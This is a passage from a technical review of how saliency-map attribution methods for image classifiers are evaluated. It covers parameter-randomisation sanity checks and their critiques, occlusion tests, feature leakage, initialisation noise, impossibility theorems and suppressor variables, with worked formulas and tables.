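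The comparison isn't quite fair, because it uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. In the paper's appendix, the rank correlation for images also falls to about zero as soon as the last layer is randomised, again for both versions. Part of the difference between images and text therefore probably comes from the measures. But a list of token scores has no recognisable outline, so the visual illusion that makes Integrated Gradients look unchanged on images has no obvious counterpart in text.

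### Pictures with only one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the tests. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight it, and a map for a random network could reasonably do the same. The two maps would then be similar even if the method had no fault. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same problem with ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object.

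They express this as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. Its four variables are the task $T$, the choice $M$ between a trained and a random model, the image $X$, and the heat map $S$.

$$T \to M, \qquad T \to X, \qquad M \to S, \qquad X \to S$$

The task affects the model, because the trained network learned that task, and it affects the image, because the test images come from the same task. The model and the heat map could therefore be associated through the route $M \leftarrow T \to X \to S$, and not only because one influences the other. To remove this confounding, Yona and Greenfeld compare maps for every task that could have produced the image and average the differences:

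$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one. Adebayo and colleagues in effect used only the natural task for each set of images.

"Confounding" is a doubtful term here because the test always compares two maps of the same image, and holding $X$ fixed already blocks that route in the graph as drawn. The formula is more convincing as a point about how far the test's results generalise. The trained network differs between tasks, so a method that looks insensitive on one task may respond clearly to the model on another.

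Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to look somewhere that a random one has no reason to prefer:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of an MNIST digit with probability one half and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. They then explained this network's output on ordinary, complete digits.
- **Added shapes.** They left a digit alone or added a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, each with 99 per cent test accuracy.
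- **Paired photographs.** They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side in random order. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and the other from a group that included baboon. The correct label was always the class from the first group, so the network had to ignore the baboon. A ResNet18 network reached about 77 per cent accuracy.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on all three tasks. For the paired photographs, both methods highlighted only the espresso when applied to the trained network. They highlighted both photographs when applied to a random network and to one trained on ImageNet but not on this task.

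The evidence is mostly example maps, without similarity scores, so the reader has to judge by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Judging by eye is less arbitrary here, though, because Yona and Greenfeld designed the tasks and knew which object the network needed.

The experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that the method's maps depend on the learned filters nearest the image. A network that must ignore baboons may filter them out in its early layers, and they would then be missing from the map too. But Yona and Greenfeld didn't compare maps for two competing logits of one network, so their results don't answer the complaint that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class. The new criterion is also easy to satisfy, since a difference on one well-chosen task is enough.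 Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

### Why noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a method can do well on the test by being noisy. SSIM compares two maps patch by patch and multiplies two factors. The first compares the average scores and is never larger than 1 in size. The second compares the patterns:

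$$s = \frac{2\,\text{cov} + C_2}{v_1 + v_2 + C_2}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of the two maps, $\text{cov}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant that depends on the range of the scores. The covariance is high if both maps are bright in the same places and zero if their patterns are unrelated. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose covariance is not negative, those with zero covariance have the lowest expected SSIM in absolute value. This lowest value is at most

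$$\frac{C_2}{v_1 + v_2 + C_2}$$

Suppose both variances are 0.05 and $C_2$ is 0.0009. The pattern factor $s$ then takes these values:

| Relation between the two maps | Covariance | Pattern factor |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern | 0.05 | 1 |
| Partly similar pattern | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Unrelated noise | 0 | 0.009 |

A method that draws fresh noise for each network scores about 0.009 on this test, which is almost perfect, although its maps explain nothing. Rank correlation has the same weakness, since unrelated noise gives a correlation of zero. The mean squared difference between maps scaled to equal strength has it too. Its maximum is about 2 when the average scores are near zero, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to that in the experiments of Binder and colleagues.

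The gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so a low similarity score may mean that the method followed a real change in the model or only that its maps are noisy. The score can't distinguish the two. The random weights can add to the noise. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suspect that the way they drew their random weights made the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier.

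Scaling also affects the result. Adebayo and colleagues scaled maps by their extreme values, so one unusually large score can dim all the other pixels. Binder and colleagues instead divided by the square root of the average squared score, which depends less on any single pixel.

A method can pass a randomisation test only because its maps are noisy, but noise can't explain why guided backpropagation fails. To argue that a failure doesn't count against a method, a critic has to show that the trained and randomised models should produce similar maps.

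### What random upper layers leave intact

Binder and colleagues make that argument too. They split a network into its trained lower layers $\phi$ and its randomised upper layers $g$, so the output is $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some pixel, the output can't respond to it either, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero before and after randomisation.

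They showed this on VGG-16 with a version of relevance propagation. After they randomised every layer above layer 12, the maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and a golfer's flagstick, and still gave little importance to the surface of a lake and an area of grass. A map of layer 12's own activations showed much of the same pattern.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Imagine a unit in the first random layer that receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, with every large one at least $K$ times any small one. Its new weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large activations together contribute a positive amount, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is at most

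$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{n_S/n_L}}\right)$$

With $K = 10$ and equal numbers of each, this probability is about 3 per cent. It rises to 25 per cent with a hundred times as many small activations, so the strength of the effect depends on the network. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that they were low.

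Skip connections preserve even more. A skip connection copies a layer's input past that layer and adds it to the layer's output, so the signal has a route around the random weights. Near a given image, the network's output is then roughly

$$\hat{f}(x; \theta) = A(x; \theta) + B(x)$$

where only $A$ depends on the randomised weights $\theta$. Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The relevance map hardly changed. The part that went through the random layer was very different, but the larger part that went through the skip connection stayed the same. Since the model's output had largely survived, a faithful map should have stayed similar.

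This is a strong objection to randomising one layer at a time in a network with skip connections. It is a weaker objection to the cascade, which randomises the last layer first and so makes the logits arbitrary. A map may be right to keep the grass dark, because the features below the last layer are still trained, but the random last layer combines those features differently. Parts of the fish that supported the original class may now count against it or hardly matter, and a faithful map should show that. As Binder and colleagues note, the problem is greatest for absolute scores, which can't show a change of sign.

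Trained lower layers also can't explain Nie and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation reproduced fine details of a photograph in a VGG-16 with entirely random weights. The objection therefore justifies some similarity between the maps, but not the nearly identical maps that guided backpropagation produced when it failed the test.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) had already called for less disruptive tests, because randomising a layer or training on corrupted labels changes a network so much. Binder and colleagues go further and doubt that top-down randomisation measures anything relevant to a well-trained network in use.

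### A different ranking from occlusion

An occlusion test leaves the trained network unchanged and alters the image. Binder and colleagues took the 30 highest-scoring regions in each heat map, replaced them one after another with blurred copies, and measured how far the model's score fell. They tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images.

Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But on the randomisation test, guided backpropagation did worse than all three. Binder and colleagues see this reversal as evidence that the randomisation test shouldn't be used to rank methods.

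Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, found a similar order with a different occlusion test. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the image's average colour, 112 at a time, until they had replaced 20 per cent of the pixels. They measured the area under the curve of the logit's fall, where a larger area means a faster fall.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 2.302 | 1.757 |
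| Integrated Gradients | 1.851 | 1.226 |
| Random order of pixels | 1.585 | 1.067 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.245 | 0.838 |

Guided backpropagation had one advantage here, because Zimmermann and Loho chose its best layer using a separate set of images but kept the default settings for Integrated Gradients.

The last two rows show why the occlusion test can't settle the dispute by itself. Grad-CAM++ did worse than removing pixels at random. Random removal scatters grey dots across the picture, which may confuse the network more than a single grey area would, even if that area covers something important. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that covering regions makes an image partly implausible, and that different ways of covering them give different measurements. They still prefer occlusion in one respect, because it tests the trained network that people want to understand.

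Guided backpropagation may also benefit from photographs with a single object, as it seemed to in the occlusion experiment by Gu and colleagues. The two tests may disagree because occlusion measures whether a method finds pixels the model needs, while randomisation measures whether its heat map changes with the weights.

### Two repaired versions of the test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two modified tests, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports detailed results for both. The tests avoid leaving trained layers beneath random ones by either randomising layers from the image upwards or examining only the fully randomised network.

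The Smooth version deals with noise by adding random noise to the image 50 times, averaging the resulting maps for each network, and comparing the two averages. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps became considerably more similar after randomisation, which is a worse result. Guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule of relevance propagation barely changed.

Averaging out the noise in the maps shrank the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise did help the gradient methods, as Binder and colleagues had argued, but removing it closed only about a tenth of the gap. Averaging a gradient map over noisy copies of the image also turns it into a SmoothGrad map, so the test no longer evaluates the plain gradient that a user would see. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of the method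 and that removing it may bias the result.

The Efficient version compares the complexity of the maps instead of their similarity. It sorts the scores of a map $e$ into $B$ bins, calculates the share $p_i$ of pixels in each, and computes the entropy, which is highest when the pixels are spread evenly over the bins:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i, \qquad q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

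Here $\hat{e}$ is the map from the fully randomised network. Suppose 70 per cent of the trained network's scores are in one of four bins and 10 per cent are in each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If randomisation spreads the scores evenly, the entropy rises to 1.39 and $q = 0.47$. Hedström and colleagues expect a rise for a faithful method, because a random network's output is less certain and its explanation should contain less information.

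This version needs only two maps per image and no similarity measure, but a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If randomisation moved every high score from a dog to the grass behind it, $q$ would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely.

Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods and a random map on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and the small network LeNet. No method was best in every setting. The random map ranked lower than on the original test, which is an improvement, but in some settings it still beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of relevance propagation.

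Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient methods, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it explains the model better. Nie and colleagues found that its map of a random network includes background that the trained network's map leaves out. This extra detail could raise the entropy even though the object remains visible in both maps. A gradient map is already speckled before randomisation, so its entropy may rise less.

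To check the tests, Hedström and colleagues made small and large changes to the images and to the networks' weights. A reliable test should give stable scores and rankings after small changes and react to large ones. They combined these properties into a reliability score from 0 to 1 and calculated it for 16 combinations of data, network and methods. The Efficient version scored best in nine and the Smooth version in seven, so the original test never scored best. But the Efficient and Smooth versions each scored lower than the original in four combinations. The best score was only 0.74, and several differences were smaller than their standard deviations.

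### A yes-or-no check

Some recent work uses the test alongside other evaluations. Zimmermann and Loho developed attribution methods that split a trained network into two parts with only non-negative weights. They evaluated the maps mainly by occlusion, localisation of the labelled object, and stability under small changes to the image. In an appendix, they added parameter randomisation as a "complementary diagnostic tool", citing the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

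They randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and used three measures of similarity. SplitLRP and SplitCAM are two of their own methods, and the table shows one setting of each.

| Method | Edge-orientation similarity | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitLRP | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
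| SplitCAM | 0.724 | 0.194 | 0.174 |

SplitLRP's rank correlation of 1.000 means that randomising the weights left the pixels in almost exactly the same order, so only the sizes of the scores can have changed much. Judged by SSIM alone, SplitLRP looks more sensitive to the weights than Integrated Gradients. Zimmermann and Loho report the result as a failure of their own method, of a kind the test is good at finding, and attribute it to the way the non-negative weights make signals grow.

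They are less cautious about SplitCAM, whose low similarities they take as proof of "exceptionally strong dependence on the learned weights". But SplitCAM has a much higher edge-orientation similarity than the gradient and a higher rank correlation than Integrated Gradients. Lower similarity wouldn't prove stronger dependence anyway, since noise also lowers it.

The choice of measure also affects test results on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the cascade on a vision transformer and found that randomising the classification layer reduced rank correlation more sharply than Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves.

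Binder and colleagues conclude that similarity scores should serve only to test whether randomisation affects the explanation at all. Hedström and colleagues also treat dependence on the weights as a yes-or-no question, and they warn against judging a method by any single measure. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the weights, but they reject the test as a reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

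Whether a method passes still depends on what counts as a change. Hedström and colleagues say that all the methods they tested pass, because every map changed at least slightly. By that standard, the test rules out little more than an edge detector. A stricter cut-off would have to allow for the fact that two unrelated maps of the same photograph can be similar. Sundararajan and Taly measured a correlation of 0.424 between two such maps.

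## Does a method that passes the tests show what the model uses?

The plain gradient passed the parameter-randomisation test, and its maps change when the user explains a different class. These results don't show that the network relies on the pixels with high gradient scores, because two networks can assign the same probabilities to every image and still have completely different gradient maps.

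### Same probabilities, different maps

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this by adding one function to every logit. Let $g(x)$ be any function of the image, and let the new logits be $\tilde S_c = S_c + g$. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so $g$ drops out:

$$\tilde P_c = \frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

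The gradient of every logit, however, gains the gradient of $g$:

$$\frac{\partial \tilde S_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}$$

For example, take a network with two inputs and the logits $S_{\text{cat}} = 3x_1$ and $S_{\text{dog}} = x_1$. A second network adds $g = 5x_2$ to both. For the input (1, 1) they give:

| | Original network | With $g$ added |
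|---|---|---|
| "Cat" logit | 3 | 8 |
| "Dog" logit | 1 | 6 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the "cat" logit | (3, 0) | (3, 5) |
| Gradient of the "dog" logit | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
| Gradient of the log-probability of "cat" | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) |

Changing $x_2$ never changes the probabilities of either network. Yet in the second network $x_2$ gets the highest score in both maps.

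The last row of the table stays the same because the log-probability subtracts what the logits have in common:

$$\log P_c = S_c - \log\sum_k e^{S_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}$$

Adding $g$ adds $\partial g/\partial x$ to the first term and $\sum_k P_k\,\partial g/\partial x$ to the second. These are equal because the probabilities add up to one, so they cancel. Subtracting the "dog" gradient from the "cat" gradient also removes $g$, which is another argument for contrastive maps.

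The parameter-randomisation test would not expose the second network, because its $g$ has its own weight, the 5, and randomising that weight changes the map. Comparing the maps for different classes is more useful here, since a large $g$ makes them all look alike.

Explaining the log-probability instead of the logit also has problems. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability is the difference between the two logit gradients multiplied by $1 - P_c$, so it is close to zero when the network is confident. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can then dominate the remaining gradient. The log-probability can also be manipulated. Adding a ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to it, with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, changes the training loss by at most 0.001 but can change the slope by as much as 10.

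### What a readable gradient may show

Developers don't normally add such a function to a classifier. But the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the part that all the logits share. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this part may describe how typical an image is.

They treat $e^{S_c(x)}$, divided by a constant, as the probability density of seeing image $x$ together with class $c$. Bayes' rule then gives back the ordinary softmax, and the logit gradient splits into two parts:

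$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x}$$

The term with $P_c$ concerns the choice between classes. The term with $p(x)$ points towards images that are more probable under this implicit model, whatever their class. If a gradient map outlines a bird, the outline may come from either term.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested whether gradients become more readable as the implicit model improves. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score-matching, a penalty that pulls the implicit density towards that of real images. Another used a penalty with the opposite effect, and a third penalised large gradients. To judge the implicit models, they changed random inputs step by step to raise a logit, then checked whether a separately trained classifier recognised the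 resulting images.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score-matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Opposite of score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60 | 80.07 |

The gradient maps of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks looked clearer than those of the standard network, and the network trained with the opposite penalty had the noisiest maps. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks also kept their accuracy best in an occlusion test, in which Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's average value.

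Those networks might simply cope better with missing pixels, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to remove for the standard network. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks worked better than the standard network's own. They take this as support for their hypothesis, but it also casts doubt on the occlusion test, because maps that contain no information about the standard network's weights beat maps computed from those weights. Maps seem to do well on the test if they mark the parts of a photograph that matter to classifiers in general.

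The link to an implicit model of images is plausible but unproven. The penalty on large gradients produced more recognisable images than score-matching did, although it isn't designed to model images. Smoothness may therefore explain both the recognisable images and the readable maps. The standard network also gave noisy inputs a higher density than real photographs, which makes it a poor model of images. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce any agreement between the two densities.

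They advise against explaining models with logit gradients and recommend that occlusion tests measure probabilities or accuracy. The logit can fall because $g$ fell, even if the prediction doesn't change. This objection applies to Zimmermann and Loho's occlusion test, which measured the fall in the logit.

### Scores on a block without information

A gradient map can mark irrelevant pixels without any hidden $g$. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST to check this. Each image has two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains the same kind of square pattern in every image, so it carries no information about the label.

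Standard networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on this task, and blanking out the null block almost never changed their predictions. A map of the evidence should therefore highlight the digit. The gradient maps of a fully connected network and a ResNet-18 highlighted both blocks.

Shah and colleagues call the cause feature leakage. In other images the digit appears where this image has its null block, so the network has learned to respond to digits in both places. The gradient then marks places where a digit could appear. To test this, they trained new networks on images with the digit always on top. These networks' gradient maps highlighted the digit but not the null block.

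For example, suppose each image has five positions, only one of which is nonzero, and that value is 1 or −1 depending on the label. A model can classify the image by adding up all five positions and checking the sign of the sum. For the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the gradient of the sum is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so the empty positions score as high as the one with the evidence.

Shah and colleagues prove a related result for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Each input has $d$ blocks. One block in the first half carries the signal, and the others contain only weak noise. They show that at least one classifier with the largest possible margin (the widest gap between the classes) has a gradient of the same size on every block in the first half and zero on the rest. According to earlier theory, training approaches a classifier with the largest margin if it converges. They don't establish whether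 there are other classifiers with the largest margin that don't leak this way.

In the five-position model, gradient times input would mark only the right position, because the input is zero at the others. Multiplying by the input doesn't help on BlockMNIST, because the null block contains bright lines. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, relevance propagation and occlusion all gave scores to the null block when applied to standard networks.

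The occlusion result complicates the interpretation, because it means covering parts of the null block changed the network's output. The output therefore depended somewhat on the null block, even though the block hardly ever changed the predicted class.

One could also defend the gradient as a correct measure of the network's sensitivity, since drawing part of a digit into the null block would change the logit. Shah and colleagues accept that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but point out that users read heat maps as showing which regions of this image mattered to the prediction. Such a user would wrongly conclude that the square pattern was important evidence.

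The leakage largely disappeared after adversarial training, in which developers alter the training images slightly to make the network err and then train it on the altered versions. Gradient maps of these networks highlighted only the digit, as did maps from the other methods, except relevance propagation on ResNet-18. But adversarial training produces a different network, usually with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Maps of that network can't explain a standard network already in use.

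Nobody knows in advance which pixels of an ordinary photograph a network needs, so Shah and colleagues tested gradients by training new networks on parts of each image. They trained some networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients and others on only the pixels with the smallest. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave better accuracy whenever less than about 40 per cent of each image was kept. When the gradients came from adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients gave better accuracy. This comparison assumes that the new network learns the same features as the original, so it is weaker evidence than BlockMNIST about what the original network used.

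### Equally accurate networks, different maps

Shah and colleagues found that gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, so the leakage isn't left over from the random initial weights. But those weights can influence which solution a network ends up with, and its heat maps may differ as a result.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured this effect in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The training runs differed only in their random starting weights and in random choices during training, such as which images were processed together. The copies' accuracy on held-out images was between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent.

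For each photograph, Woerl and colleagues computed the average map $\mu$ over all the networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. They then divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

If four networks give a pixel the scores 2, −1, 3 and 0, the average is 1, the standard deviation is 1.58 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.63. A ratio below 1 means that the differences between the networks' scores are larger than what the scores have in common. The table shows the average ratios for Imagenette. KernelSHAP is one version of SHAP, and SmoothGrad here averages Integrated Gradients maps.

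| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

For the gradient on ResNet-18, the noise was about 70 per cent larger than the signal. In one photograph of a golf ball, the area highlighted for a single network barely overlapped the area highlighted in the average map. Woerl and colleagues picked such examples by hand to show how large the differences can get, so the examples aren't typical.

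Grad-CAM was the only method with ratios above 1. Part of its lead may come from discarding negative totals, which prevents scores from different networks from cancelling in the average. Removing the signs from the four scores above raises the ratio from 0.63 to 1.34 without improving agreement about which pixels matter. A check with SSIM on four photographs ranked the methods in a broadly similar order, so signs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

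In tests on small networks, more layers made the maps noisier and wider layers made them more consistent. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered the ratio sharply. In one comparison, giving every network the same starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.830, so the starting weights weren't the only source of the differences.

These differences don't prove that the methods are unfaithful. Two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different parts of an object, and faithful maps of those networks should differ. Woerl and colleagues themselves note that the maps tend to capture information about the model, not about the thing it models. This limitation is most serious for someone who uses a classifier to learn about the world, for instance to find which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will develop. A map from one network may show that it relies on features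 that another network, trained on the same samples, doesn't favour.

Averaging the maps of many networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks improve it by a factor of about 5.5. But the averaged map shows what the networks tend to have in common, and it may hide a fault in the one that a hospital uses.

The variation also makes the gradient's success in the parameter-randomisation test less convincing. If maps from two well-trained networks already differ a great deal, a large difference between maps from a trained and a random network is weaker evidence that the maps depend on what the network learned. The similarity between maps from two independently trained networks would be a useful baseline for that test.

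### One score, opposite behaviour

Even for a single fixed network, a pixel's score may not show what happens to the output when the pixel changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, every input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

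With only one input, completeness determines the score. All four models below output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$, and each consists of two straight pieces that meet at $x = 1$. The image has $x = 2$.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

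Models A, B and C all have a score of 2. Raising $x$ slightly raises the output of A, lowers that of B and has no effect on C. Near $x = 2$, model D differs from A only by a constant, but its score is 0. A user who infers from a positive score that raising $x$ would raise the output is wrong about B and C. If the models also had other inputs, and each added the same function of those inputs alone to its output, A and B would have identical heat maps.

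The theorem needs two conditions besides completeness and linearity. Part of the baseline must lie outside the range of values the user is asking about, because the proof changes the model there to produce any desired score. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to allow such changes. ReLU networks usually are, since they can represent any piecewise linear function.

Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the image and any number, some model has exactly that behaviour and exactly that number as its score. The score alone therefore can't separate two behaviours. Bilodeau and colleagues express this through a user who tries to decide which of two behaviours a model has. Specificity is the worst-case probability of recognising one behaviour, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of recognising the other. Whatever rule the user applies to the scores,

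$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. For instance, a score of zero on a watermark's pixels doesn't guarantee that the network ignores the watermark.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) says this theorem is about complex functions with many straight pieces, and contrasts it with its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. This overstates the contrast, because models A to D need at most one bend. But *Sum-of-Parts* also shows that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail.

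The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often scores mislead people about trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with simple models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ is a normally distributed random number. At $x = 1$, with a suitable baseline, the score and the slope have different signs in 25 to 50 per cent of these models.

They also trained networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 and changed one pixel at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing when predicting whether the output would rise and whether it was unusually sensitive to that pixel. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the image) did no better on these images, although they often did better on tabular data. The experiment sampled ten pixels per test, whereas people usually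 read heat maps by region, so it is weak evidence about whether a bright patch matters as a whole.

The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. In the table, A, B and C can be distinguished by their slopes. But the gradient isn't a reliable guide to larger changes. Lowering $x$ from 2 to 1 raises the output of B from 2 to 4, while the output of C stays at 2 throughout.

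One can test whether the output changes when certain pixels change by running the model on altered images. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1 per cent change in output with more than 90 per cent probability and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this works only for narrow questions, such as whether a small watermark matters.

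### Used by the model or associated with the label

Sometimes a map is right about the model and still misleads. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a task in which the label $z$ is either 1 or −1. One input measures the label with some noise $\eta$, and the other measures only the noise:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

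The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which removes the noise and returns $z$ exactly. Its gradient is (1, −1), so both inputs are equally important, ignoring signs. Yet $x_2$ is independent of the label, and guessing $z$ from $x_2$ alone does no better than chance. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

The model does need $x_2$. If $z = 1$ and $\eta = -1.4$, then $x_1$ is −0.4, and a model that looked only at its sign would choose the wrong class. In a more general version, Wilming and colleagues let the noise in the two inputs have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation $c$. The best weights are then

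$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. The gradient then ranks the input that carries no information about the label slightly above the one that does.

Occlusion has the same problem. Wilming and colleagues removed each input by setting its weight to zero and calculated the increase in the squared error. For $x_2$ the increase is $\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$, which is positive whenever the noise is correlated. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists many other methods that can assign importance to suppressors, including Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and LIME. Whether SHAP does so may depend on how it defines the value of a set of features.

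Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. They argue that people need this association when they compare a heat map with expert knowledge, look for new scientific relationships, or decide what to change in the world. A doctor who sees a high score for age might think that age predicts the disease, when the model only uses age to correct a blood pressure reading. An image model could use lighting, weather or an object in front of the subject in the same way.

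The natural reply is that a heat map is supposed to explain the model, and the model computes $x_1 - x_2$. By that standard, a score of zero for $x_2$ would be unfaithful. Haufe and colleagues answer that even "using a feature" is ambiguous here. The ambiguity becomes visible if one changes the noise in two different ways, starting from $z = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$:

| Change | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Model output |
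|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The noise itself rises to 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Someone edits only $x_2$ to 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

When the noise changes in the world, both inputs change and the output stays the same. Most attribution methods in effect edit $x_2$ alone, which changes the output. The score for $x_2$ correctly describes the edited input, but a user may think it describes the world.

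That score can still be useful for debugging. If the sensor that measures $x_2$ breaks and always returns zero, the model outputs $z + \eta$ and starts making mistakes. A developer would want to know about this dependence, even though $x_2$ is not associated with the label. The developer can't tell from the score whether $x_2$ is a suppressor or a spurious cue such as a watermark, because both can get high scores. The developer has to check whether the feature is associated with the label in the data.

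An alternative is to score each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, this gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and the suppressor $x_2$ a score of 0. Wilming and colleagues discuss this approach for linear models, where it gives one set of scores for the whole dataset instead of a separate map for each image. The scores also don't show that the model would fail without $x_2$.

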